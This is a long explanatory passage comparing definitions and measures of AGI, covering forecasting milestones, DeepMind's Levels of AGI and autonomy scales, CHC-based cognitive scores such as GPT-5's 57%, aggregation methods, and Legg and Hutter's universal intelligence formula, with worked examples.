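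Large effects might also come before AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how AI would rank among technologies by 2040, on a ten-level scale where electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, the experts gave a 35% chance that AI would reach level 9 or above, while their answers about AGI imply only about a 20% chance of it arriving by 2039. The comparison is rough because the first figure comes from averages and the second from medians. Still, these experts seem to think AI could matter as much as agriculture before it can outperform most professionals in every desk job.

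Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) is AI that matches or exceeds the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including learning new skills and adapting to unfamiliar situations. It is a forecasting target for people interested in AI's abilities rather than its impact. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt introduced the idea in 2024, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, later adopted it.

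Sarma and colleagues call TED-AI a higher bar than HLMI because it compares AI with experts rather than typical workers. This is true of Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI, but the definition in the Grace surveys covers every task, including physical ones, and requires AI to be cheaper as well as better. A system that was better than every lawyer and physicist at cognitive work but could not repair a roof would qualify as TED-AI but not as HLMI under the Grace definition.

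The AI Futures Project also forecasts milestones on either side of TED-AI. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) requires superintelligence to be "much better than the best humans" at virtually all cognitive tasks, whereas TED-AI only has to match them. An earlier milestone is the automated coder, which *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as reached when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This definition avoids the need to list tasks, but an outsider could only guess which the company would choose.

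### What to ask before comparing two forecasts

The differences can affect policy. In exercises that RAND ran in 2024, participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. Before setting one forecast of "AGI" against another, a reader should ask:

1. What has to happen by the date? It could be a system working inside a laboratory, a product on sale or a change in the economy.
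2. Can one hard item delay the whole thing? FAOL has to wait for the last occupation, while the Forecasting Research Institute's definition lets AI fail at one task in ten.
3. Who decides that it has happened? Metaculus relies on tests and the Forecasting Research Institute on its panel's opinion. Nobody has that role for HLMI.
4. Does the date depend on an assumption, such as undisturbed science or AGI arriving before 2100?
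5. Who answered, when, and in what format? Forecasts can age within weeks. In spring 2026 the median expert expected that, by the end of the year, AI would manage software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80% success. METR reported a model at 3 hours 6 minutes before the survey had even closed.

In 2026, the expert panel's date for "AGI" was 2050, while Metaculus's was April 2030. The panel's definition requires AI to outperform nine in ten professionals in every desk job at a limited cost, whereas Metaculus's requires it to pass four tests. The forecasters are also different people, so nobody can say how much of the 20-year gap is due to the definitions. Changes over time within one series are easier to interpret. Between 2022 and 2023, researchers' date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and their date for FAOL moved 48 years earlier, so their expectations clearly shifted under both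 definitions.

Some disagreement would remain even with a shared definition. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will arrive.

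## Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) uses a grid in place of the single threshold that a forecast of one date for AGI requires. The grid's rows are levels of performance compared with people, and its columns are for generality, the paper's word for breadth. The paper came from Google DeepMind, and its eight authors include Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI to Goertzel two decades earlier.

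"Levels of AGI" bases its framework on the standard scale for self-driving cars, which runs from no automation to full automation. The driving scale lets people discuss what a Level 3 car should be allowed to do without first agreeing on when a car counts as self-driving.

### The grid

| Level | Performance | Narrow: a clearly scoped task or set of tasks | General: a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills |
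|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | Not applicable | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks online |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Google Assistant, Watson | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, the image generators Imagen and DALL-E 2 | None yet |
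| 4. Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | None yet |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold (protein structures), Stockfish (chess) | None yet; this cell is artificial superintelligence |

"Levels of AGI" describes these placements as approximate, and they are old. The latest revision, from September 2025, still dates its assessment of language models to September 2023, although the grid includes Gemini, which Google announced in December 2023. The empty cells in the last column therefore don't show whether the systems of late 2026 would reach those levels.

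A general system's level depends on how well it does on "most" cognitive tasks. Competent AGI has to reach at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most of them and may do much better on some. In 2023, "Levels of AGI" rated ChatGPT and its rivals Competent at short essays and simple code but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right, and therefore Emerging AGI overall.

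The paper defines artificial superintelligence (ASI), its top general level, as a system that does a wide range of tasks better than any human can. Morris and colleagues add that it might also do things no human can do at all, such as decoding thoughts from brain signals or communicating with animals. Unlike Bostrom's definition, this one doesn't require a wide margin, so a system that narrowly beat the best human at each task would qualify. *From AGI to ASI*, a 2026 Google DeepMind paper that Legg also co-wrote, requires ASI to outperform large groups of experts on virtually all tasks. A system could therefore reach the top of the 2023 grid without meeting the 2026 definition.

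The grid can also be used to classify other definitions of AGI. The researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the best language models were already AGI, which corresponds to Emerging AGI on the grid. "Levels of AGI" considers Competent AGI the closest match for most older definitions. It places the definition in OpenAI's charter at Exceptional, which looks too high, because an AI only has to be better than about half of bookkeepers, not 99% of them, to outperform a typical one.

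### Six principles and what they rule out

Morris and colleagues examined nine earlier definitions and drew six principles from them. The most basic is to define AGI by what a system can do, not how it works. AGI therefore need not be conscious, understand things as a person does or resemble the brain. This principle rules out the philosopher John Searle's "strong AI", a programmed computer that really is a mind, as a definition, because scientists have no agreed test for consciousness. It also rules out the part of Gubrud's definition that compares AI with the brain's complexity.

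Another principle is to count potential rather than deployment. A system that has been shown to be able to do the required tasks is AGI even if nobody uses it. This excludes definitions based on jobs replaced or money earned, such as OpenAI and Microsoft's reported profit threshold.

"Levels of AGI" also doesn't require physical tasks, though it accepts that a robot body would make a system more general. This excludes the "coffee test" of Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and a variant by cognitive scientist Gary Marcus in which the AI must cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. It would also exclude the model car task in Metaculus's harder question. The paper does require "metacognitive" abilities, such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, so a system with a huge but fixed set of skills would not be AGI.

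The remaining principles are more about how to measure progress:

- A definition should cover both generality and performance. AlphaFold fails for lack of generality, and a chatbot that attempts everything but is often wrong fails for lack of performance.
- Tests should use realistic tasks that people value, including for social or artistic reasons. This rules out tasks chosen mainly because a computer can score them easily.
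- A definition should describe the path to AGI and not only the end of it, so that policymakers can look for different risks at each stage. The authors associate Expert AGI with job losses across many industries, and the two highest levels with threats to human survival.

Rating a system by its potential is hard to reconcile with testing it under realistic conditions. "Levels of AGI" rates DALL-E 2 as Expert in theory but says it may be only Competent in practice, because most users cannot write prompts that get the best out of it. The paper calls for benchmarks that approximate performance in use, but it also holds that use should not be part of the definition. Presumably the test would allow a skilled operator, but the paper doesn't specify how skilled.

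### A separate scale for autonomy

OpenAI's charter requires AGI to be "highly autonomous". Morris and colleagues treat autonomy separately, because the people who design and use a system decide how much to let it do. Their autonomy scale describes how work is divided between the person and the AI.

| Autonomy level | Who does what | Example | AI that would probably make it workable |
|---|---|---|---|
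| 0. No AI | The human does everything | Sketching with a pencil | None needed |
| 1. Tool | The human controls the task and automates minor parts | Checking grammar | Competent narrow AI |
| 2. Consultant | The AI does substantial work when asked | Summarising documents | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
| 3. Collaborator | The human and the AI are equal partners | Training against a chess program | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI |
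| 4. Expert | The AI leads and the human guides it or does sub-tasks | Using AI to advance science | Expert AGI |
| 5. Agent | The AI is fully autonomous | An autonomous personal assistant | Exceptional AGI or ASI |

Better AI makes more of these arrangements possible, but nobody has to choose the most autonomous one. Even if self-driving cars could go everywhere, a driving instructor would still want a car that couldn't drive itself. A system that outperformed 99% of skilled adults but only answered questions would be Exceptional AGI on the grid. It would probably not meet the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, because it would lack autonomy.

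The last column is a set of predictions, and some of them look shaky. A self-driving taxi works without a driver, although driving is all it can do. Companies also sell "agents" that are far below the 99th percentile at most tasks. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, quote OpenAI's description of agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". These examples may fall short of full autonomy as *Levels of AGI* uses the term, since the paper assumes that the AI acts as people intend without constant supervision and knows when to consult them.

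### Working out a system's level

Suppose cognitive work consists of ten equally important types of task, and a system is at the 99th percentile of skilled adults on six and at the 30th percentile on the other four.

If "most" means more than half, the system is Exceptional AGI, because six out of ten is enough. If "most" means at least seven out of ten, one of the weak types has to be included, and the system is only Emerging AGI. It skips Competent and Expert because it has no scores between the 30th and 99th percentiles. Performance at the 30th percentile of skilled adults may be much better than an unskilled human's, but the grid has no level between Emerging and Competent.

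The paper doesn't settle which reading is right. It uses "most tasks" to define the levels and elsewhere refers to "the majority" of a future AGI benchmark. But the authors expect the required share to be "a very high percentage", though probably not 100%, since people are generally intelligent without being good at everything. They decline to set a figure such as 90% and call the question open. They also leave open whether some abilities, such as learning new skills, should be compulsory, in which case a system could fail because it is weak at a single type of task.

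*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a later paper, points towards the stricter reading. It describes a system's AGI level as a "floor" of general capability with spikes of higher ability above it. If the floor is the system's lowest score, the imaginary system is Emerging AGI, however good it is at the other six types of task. But the paper also describes "valleys" of lower performance alongside the floor, so "floor" may not mean the strict minimum.

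The level also depends on who counts as skilled. The 2023 paper compares a system with adults who "possess the relevant skill", and says that for English writing, only literate, fluent adults should count. That works for writing, but many skills have no clear boundary. For example, it is unclear whether someone who took one programming course ten years ago has the skill of programming.

Suppose that for each type of task, 1,000 out of 20,000 adults do it professionally, another 1,000 are beginners, and the rest can't do it. The system does better than all the beginners and everyone without the skill. It also does better than 990 of the professionals on each type of task where it is strong, and 300 on each type where it is weak.

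| Who counts as skilled | Percentile on the six strong types | Percentile on the four weak types | Level if six types are enough | Level if seven are needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The best 100 professionals | 90th | 0 | Expert | Emerging |
| All 1,000 professionals | 99th | 30th | Exceptional | Emerging |
| Professionals and beginners | 99.5th | 65th | Exceptional | Competent |
| All 20,000 adults | 99.95th | 96.5th | Exceptional | Expert |

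The same system can therefore be rated anywhere from Emerging to Exceptional. Widening the comparison group matters most for the weak types, because each beginner added is one more person the system outperforms.

Even with a consistent rule for who counts as skilled, the 50th percentile would be much harder to reach on some tasks than on others. Nearly every adult in an English-speaking country counts as skilled at writing English, so reaching the 50th percentile requires only an ordinary letter. If only surgeons count as skilled at planning an operation, reaching it requires planning as well as an average surgeon. Later Google DeepMind papers have moved away from using skilled adults as the comparison group. *From AGI to ASI* equates its own notion of AGI with Competent AGI, but describes it as "median human-level", without the word "skilled". The company's 2026 cognitive framework, by Burnell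 and colleagues, builds on the levels but uses a broad sample of adults.

Another way to summarise the imaginary system is to average its scores across tasks. For each task, Morris, Altman and colleagues take the AI's score, subtract the human average and divide by the human standard deviation, which measures how much people's scores vary. They suggest capping the result, for example at 3 in either direction, so that one extraordinary ability cannot dominate the average. If human scores are normally distributed, the system's six scores at the 99th percentile are each 2.33 standard deviations above the human average, and its four at the 30th percentile are each 0.52 below it. The system's average is then (6 × 2.33 − 4 × 0.52) ÷ 10, or 1.19, which corresponds to the 88th percentile and would make it Competent and almost Expert.

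That average would hide how uneven the system's results are, so Morris, Altman and colleagues also propose a "jaggedness index", the standard deviation of the results across tasks. The index is zero if a system is equally far ahead of people, or equally far behind, on everything. For the imaginary system it is about 1.4. Their example uses only two tests, a mathematics competition and a set of visual puzzles, on which Gemini 2.5 Pro has an index of 1.50 and the newer Gemini 3 Pro 0.91. The newer model did better on both tests but improved more on the puzzles, where Gemini 2.5 Pro had been weak.

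Even this illustration has the problem of who counts as skilled. The people in the mathematics comparison are described as experts, but those in the puzzle comparison are not. If both comparisons had used ordinary adults, Gemini's lead in mathematics would almost certainly have been larger and its profile more jagged.

### Generality as a matter of degree

The grid has six rows for performance but only two columns for generality, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, call the grid a valuable starting point but object that generality comes in degrees. Morris and colleagues' definition allows for degrees, since it treats generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given standard, but their grid doesn't record them. AlphaGo, which plays one game, is in the same column as a voice assistant that sets alarms,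 answers questions and plays music.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose five steps above zero:

| Step | What the system can do | Their example |
|---|---|---|
| G.1 | Master one specific task | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | Master a closely related set of tasks | A Waymo self-driving car |
| G.3 | Work successfully in several domains that need different cognitive abilities | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| G.4 | Work successfully in the majority of human cognitive domains | None given |
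| G.5 | Do every human cognitive task | None given |

They are interested in governance, and the extra steps are useful for that. A regulator can deal with a Waymo car through traffic law, but a fault in a system that works in many domains may cause problems in several industries at once. Besides generality, they rate a system's autonomy, the complexity of the goals it can pursue and its power to affect its surroundings. The Waymo car scores higher than ChatGPT-3.5 on all three, although it is less general.

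The new scale does less to fix the problem with "most tasks". "Majority" at G.4 is just as vague, and the scale has no percentiles, so "mastery" could mean almost any level of performance. The imaginary system is at G.4 if mastery means the 99th percentile, because it then masters six of the ten types, but at G.5 if mastery means the 30th percentile.

The answer also depends on how the domains are divided. Suppose the six strong types are three kinds of writing and three kinds of programming, while the weak ones are perception, memory, planning and social skills. If these count as ten domains, the system has mastered a majority. If writing and programming count as one domain each, it has mastered two out of six and falls to G.3, which covers everything from two domains to half of them. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are both at G.3, even though Claude had better reasoning and could operate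 a computer. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel record those advantages under their other three properties.

A more complete fix would keep the percentiles and report the share of task types on which a system reaches each one. The imaginary system would be "at the 99th percentile on 60% of task types and at least the 30th on all of them". That description fits Morris and colleagues' definition of generality and avoids having to define "most". It still requires agreement on a list of tasks and a comparison group of people, and it is too long for a headline or a contract.

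Legg has since described a simpler scale in Google DeepMind's podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025). According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, the scale runs from minimal AGI through full AGI to ASI. Minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do, while full AGI covers the whole range of human thought, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies. In the definition of minimal AGI, "most" refers to people instead of tasks. Surgery is excluded because most people can't do it, so nobody has to decide which surgeons to compare the AI with. Someone would still have to list what most people can do.

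## AGI as a score on human cognitive tests

Two research teams have drawn on more than a century of psychologists' work listing and testing human abilities to make "human-level" measurable. In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors published *A Definition of AGI*, which gives an AI system a score from 0% to 100%, with 100% meaning AGI. In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead proposed a profile of ten scores, each relative to a sample of adults.

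Hendrycks and colleagues count a system as AGI if it has at least "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Versatility means the breadth of a system's abilities, and proficiency means its level in each one. The definition covers only mental abilities, not motor skills or touch, and doesn't require the specialised know-how that employers pay for. Hendrycks and colleagues reject profit as a sign of AGI because narrow technologies such as the iPhone can also generate billions of dollars.

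### Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

The list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. Its main evidence is the way people's test scores vary together. People who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others, a pattern Charles Spearman noticed in 1904, but some scores are more closely related than others. Someone who can define rare words will probably know some history too, but may be no better than average at mentally rotating shapes. A statistical method called factor analysis finds groups of tests with closely related scores, and psychologists treat each group as a measure of one ability.

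CHC theory arranges abilities in three layers. General intelligence, or *g*, is at the top and accounts for what all the tests have in common. The middle layer contains broad abilities such as visual processing, and the bottom layer contains more than 80 narrow ones, such as scanning a picture quickly. Since about 2000, nearly all major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals have followed the theory, whether or not their makers acknowledged it.

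The psychologist Kevin McGrew's version of the theory has 16 broad abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues, including McGrew, left out six physical or sensory abilities and made ten domains from the rest.

### The ten domains and the scores

Each domain is worth 10 points, which Hendrycks and colleagues divide among narrower abilities. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has 4 points for induction, 2 for deduction, 2 for working out what other people believe, 1 for planning and 1 for adaptation. The adaptation test is a card-sorting game in which the player has to discover an unstated rule from feedback on each move.

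| Domain | Sample task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Where GPT-5 lost points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Describe the end of the Cold War | 8 | 9 | Culture |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 | Nowhere |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 | Nowhere |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities using only direct flights | 0 | 7 | Induction, adaptation |
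| Working memory | Pick out the nonsense words in a short list and put them in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 | Sounds, images, video |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 | Everywhere |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 | Made-up facts, some fluency tasks |
| Visual processing | Work out which flat shape folds into a cube | 0 | 4 | Visual reasoning, mazes, some perception and image generation |
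| Auditory processing | Judge which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 | Speech sounds, rhythm, music, some voice quality |
| Speed | Draw circles with a mouse for 20 seconds | 3 | 3 | Everything except reading, writing and arithmetic |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** | |

Some tasks are questions with false premises, such as what key strategy Napoleon used to win his South African campaign. The right answer is that he never fought there. Neither model earned any of the 4 points for avoiding made-up facts.

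The zero for memory storage means that neither model could keep what it learned from recent experience, which Hendrycks and colleagues call a form of "amnesia". They argue that a long context window (the text a model can consider at once) is no substitute, because it takes a lot of computation and fails when a task builds up days or weeks of material. They suggest that a real long-term memory might be a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.

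An earlier version of *A Definition of AGI* gave GPT-5 a total of 58%. Its summary listed 5 points for working memory, but the detailed scores added up to 4, and the current version uses 4. The project's website lists no model newer than GPT-5, so the models of 2026 have no official scores. Those models could not score higher than GPT-5 in mathematics, because GPT-5 already has full marks.

Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks, with examples, rather than a fixed set of questions. Anyone can grade a system by hand using the best tests available at the time. This should help the definition outlast any one benchmark, and it lets graders reword questions in case a developer has trained a model on the originals. But two graders may give the same system different totals. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and leave readers to decide whether a grader's judgement is reasonable. That would be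 a problem if a contract depended on the result.

It is unclear how many people would score 100%. The sample questions cover the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule and the role of Iran's Guardian Council, and many well-educated adults would miss both. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered every area tested, not just someone with a degree. Burnell and colleagues object that existing benchmarks for AGI, including this one, lack robust comparisons with human performance. Without these, nobody knows whether an ordinary graduate would score 95% or 70%.

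### What an average hides

The total is the mean of the ten domain scores, each expressed as a percentage, so a system that scores zero in one domain loses only ten percentage points. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a high total can hide a serious weakness, and they recommend publishing the full profile of scores with it. They also compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest part, which is hard to reconcile with adding up the domain scores.

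A geometric mean penalizes low scores much more than an arithmetic mean does. It multiplies the scores together, then takes the square root if there are two scores or the tenth root if there are ten. For scores of 90 and 10, the arithmetic mean is 50 and the geometric mean is 30. For scores of 90 and 0, the arithmetic mean is 45 but the geometric mean is 0, because anything multiplied by zero is zero. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both have a geometric mean of zero, even though GPT-5's arithmetic mean is 30 points higher.

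Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, looks for a compromise. The method raises each score to a power *p*, averages the results and then takes the *p*th root:

M(p) = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) ÷ 10]^(1/p)

When *p* is 1, M(p) is the arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which weak scores pull down even more. The coherence-adjusted score is the average of M(p) over *p* from −1 to 1. Fourati used the earlier total of 58% for GPT-5.

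| | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −0.5 | p = −1 | Coherence-adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

The 16% in the middle of GPT-5's row is an artifact of how Fourati handles zeros. The formula breaks down when a score is zero and *p* is negative, so Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny number, in effect a millionth of full marks. The tenth root of a millionth is about a quarter, so the geometric mean ends up well above zero. If the tiny number were a thousand times smaller, the 16% would become 8%.

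A change in a single domain can also greatly change the adjusted score. Fourati imagines a successor identical to GPT-5 except that it scores 30% for memory storage. Its arithmetic mean is 61%, three points higher than GPT-5's, but its coherence-adjusted score is about 55%, more than double GPT-5's. A grader who gave some credit for notes saved by the harness could produce a similar jump without any change to the model.

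How the domains are divided matters almost as much. McGrew's list of 16 abilities treats long-term storage and retrieval as one ability, although later versions of CHC theory separate them. Merging them leaves nine domains and gives GPT-5 20% on the combined one, the average of 0% and 40%. Its arithmetic mean then rises from 57% to 61%, and its geometric mean from 0% to 54%.

Fourati argues that abilities depend on one another. A person with no lasting memory would struggle to learn anything else, however good their reasoning. This is persuasive for memory but less so for some other abilities. When Fourati applies the geometric mean within domains, GPT-5's score for auditory processing falls from 60% to almost nothing because it got zero for rhythm, music and speech sounds, even though it got full marks for transcribing speech. The same method would give a person who can't keep a beat a score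 near zero for auditory processing, even if they understood speech perfectly.

Fourati also points out that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on hard reasoning tests such as ARC-AGI-2, where two versions of it scored 10% to 18%. This is weak support, because percentages on different tests don't mean the same thing, and a harder or easier set of puzzles would have changed how closely the scores matched.

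*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) distinguishes CHC theory, which psychologists developed for their own purposes, from decisions about how to adapt the tests to AI, how to weight them and where to set the pass mark. Hendrycks and colleagues use equal weights, so the speed tests, which include reaction time and mouse control, together count for as much as all of mathematics. They say they did this to prioritise breadth, and accept that other weights could be reasonable.

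GPT-5's score of 57% does not mean that it was 57% of the way to AGI, because ten missing points might take six months of work or require an idea that nobody has had yet. AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, which discusses the same scores, separates gaps that ordinary engineering could close from those that need a breakthrough or a shift on the scale of the transformer, the design behind modern language models.

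### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues avoid the problem of averaging across abilities by not calculating a total. They divide cognition into ten faculties, eight of which they treat as basic building blocks:

- Perception: taking in and processing information from the senses, or from text.
- Generation: producing text, speech and actions, such as moving a cursor.
- Attention: focusing on what matters and ignoring distractions.
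- Learning: acquiring new knowledge and skills.
- Memory: storing and retrieving information over time.
- Reasoning: drawing valid conclusions.
- Metacognition: knowing about one's own thinking and controlling it.
- Executive functions: planning, resisting impulses and switching between approaches.

The other two faculties, problem solving and social cognition, use several of the building blocks together. The list has no separate faculty for mathematics, and it includes factual knowledge under memory. Burnell and colleagues also leave out speed, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but they would measure it across all ten faculties.

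An evaluation would have three stages. First, the AI system attempts a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should vary in format, since the quirks of one format can raise or lower a score, and they should be held out, meaning kept private so that developers cannot train on them. An independent organisation should audit both the tasks and the results. Second, a large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. Third, the evaluators calculate the system's percentile within this sample for each faculty.

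The people tested should be a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to finishing high school in the United States. Burnell and colleagues want the sample to capture a wide range of human ability and the knowledge people usually gain through schooling and growing up.

Burnell and colleagues expect a system above the median on all ten faculties to perform well in many real situations. It would also be a better all-rounder than most people, but it might not be able to do a skilled job. The median adult with a high-school education can't audit a company or set a broken leg, so beating that adult at problem solving wouldn't show that a system could do either.

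A system at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties would match almost anyone in the sample at almost anything the tests cover. If scores were normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of faculties, only about one person in 100,000 would do this well. Even so, the result wouldn't show that the system could match the best experts, since the sample would probably include few or none of them. Burnell and colleagues considered requiring a system to equal the best person in the sample, but the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to estimate.

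The framework has no results yet, and the profiles in the paper are of three imaginary systems. Burnell and colleagues think existing benchmarks are inadequate for the framework, because there are large gaps in their coverage of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition, and many of the good ones are public. The team is working with academics on private replacements.

### Whether human tests work on machines

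A person's score on a cognitive test can also indicate how well they would do on other tasks. Someone who can repeat eight digits backwards can probably also follow complicated instructions, because both draw on working memory. A short program can reverse a million digits without being able to follow such instructions. Psychologists say a test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. CHC theory was built from human scores, so a test that has construct validity for people may not have it for AI.

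*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) treats AI models as if they were people taking an intelligence test. Its data cover 14 benchmarks and 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, though more than half of the scores are missing. Among the 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks in mathematics, science, coding and general knowledge, a single general factor explains 90% of the variation in scores, compared with typically 40% to 60% in people.

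A model that is good at one thing is usually good at the rest, which makes AI appear more "general" than people in that sense. Much of this pattern arises because newer models are better at everything. After removing the trend over time, Krakauer gets 77%.

The general factor also seems to have weakened. It explained 92% of the variation among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 77% among seven released in the following six months. Krakauer attributes this to developers first following the same approach of using more data and larger networks, then beginning to specialise, for example in coding or long chains of reasoning. In people, by contrast, the general factor has appeared consistently across many populations and sets of tests.

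Krakauer gives several reasons why models are unusual test-takers. Developers design each one to improve on its predecessors, so models are not independent samples from a population the way people are. They learn from overlapping collections of text, which could make their scores rise and fall together even if their abilities have nothing else in common. Developers also train them with known benchmarks in mind.

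This evidence is limited because each of the two groups had only seven models, and the general factor was still by far the strongest pattern in both. Krakauer also used ordinary AI benchmarks rather than tests from CHC theory. Still, the results suggest that the links between an AI's abilities depend on how developers are building AI at the time. A strong mathematics score might predict good coding in one generation of models and predict it less well in the next.

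Krakauer's evidence for trade-offs between abilities looks weaker. After removing the general factor, seven of the ten pairs of benchmarks had negative correlations, and the average correlation was −0.24. But the five benchmarks contributed almost equally to the general factor, so removing it leaves five remainders that add up to roughly zero for each model. If one is high, the others have to be lower on average. When the five remainders vary by similar amounts, this alone would produce an average correlation of −0.25.

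Krakauer cites a larger analysis by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, who studied 591 models and found that a general factor explained about 66% of the variation. They called the factor achievement rather than intelligence because it resembled acquired knowledge and they found little sign that the models could reason about new problems.

### How the two frameworks respond

Hendrycks and colleagues test many narrow abilities directly. If a grader checks both whether a system can reverse digits and whether it can follow instructions, the grader doesn't have to infer one from the other. This is a good answer to the example of the digit-reversing program, which would score close to zero overall. They also treat success on any particular dataset as necessary but not sufficient evidence of an ability. However, this approach uses CHC theory mainly as a checklist. The theory's claim that these abilities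 are the natural parts of a mind, each deserving its own score, is still based on data from people.

Burnell and colleagues respond that they care about what a system can do, not how it does it. They accept that some aspects of human cognition may be irrelevant to AI and that AI may have abilities that people lack, such as sensing distances with lasers (lidar). They don't score short-term and long-term memory separately, because that distinction describes the human brain. Hendrycks and colleagues instead give 30 of their 100 points to three kinds of memory modelled on people's. A system that kept excellent notes could do well on Burnell and colleagues' memory tests but get zero for memory storage from Hendrycks and colleagues.

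Burnell and colleagues don't always follow their own principle. They write that automatic pattern matching would not usually count as reasoning, which concerns how a system reaches its answer. A test that scores only answers can't always distinguish reasoning from pattern matching, although unfamiliar problems make it harder to succeed by pattern matching alone.

Krakauer would go further, putting less emphasis on general intelligence and more on describing the many ways people, animals and machines differ. Krakauer also thinks that testing an AI without its tools is like measuring a literate person's intelligence while forbidding them to write. Burnell and colleagues largely agree on that point, since they would test the whole system, including its built-in tools.

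The best check on construct validity would be whether the scores predict how AI systems perform on real tasks. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that can't plan to struggle with long tasks, and one that is poor at social cognition to struggle with complex interactions between people, but they acknowledge that researchers still have to demonstrate these links. Researchers could give several dozen systems both the cognitive tests and a set of real projects. If systems with low planning scores finished long projects as often as the others, the planning test would be measuring something other than the ability to plan.

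## Definitions based on the ability to learn

Some researchers define intelligence by how well a system handles problems it has not met before. They think cognitive tests measure the wrong thing, because a score shows what a system can already do, including anything its developers trained it to do. For example, a human chess champion could have learned law or carpentry instead, while a chess program may be unable to learn anything else.

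### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) condensed dozens of earlier definitions of intelligence into one: an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent can be a program, an animal or a person at a keyboard. An environment responds to each of the agent's actions with an observation and a reward. Shane Legg also suggested the name AGI to Goertzel.

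One of their examples is a game in which the player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best strategy is to always guess one head. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will eventually notice and change the guess. The agent in this framework gets no instructions, so it has to learn from the rewards what it is supposed to do.

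Legg and Hutter then turned the idea into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent, and Υ(π) (upsilon of pi) is its universal intelligence.
- μ (mu) is a single environment. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, between 0 and 1.
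- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Every extra bit of program halves it, so simple environments count for most.

The set of environments is infinite, so they cannot all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter gave simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is the one to prefer. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, for example, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Under this weighting, agents that prefer simple explanations score higher on average.

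A simple example with invented numbers shows how the sum works. Suppose there are only three environments and two agents, a learner that adapts to whatever earns rewards and a specialist that plays one board game perfectly.

| Environment | Shortest program | Weight | Learner's reward | Specialist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for pressing the same button | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Reward for alternating between two buttons | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
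| The board game | 8 bits | 1/256 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| **Universal intelligence** | | | **0.325** | **0.079** |

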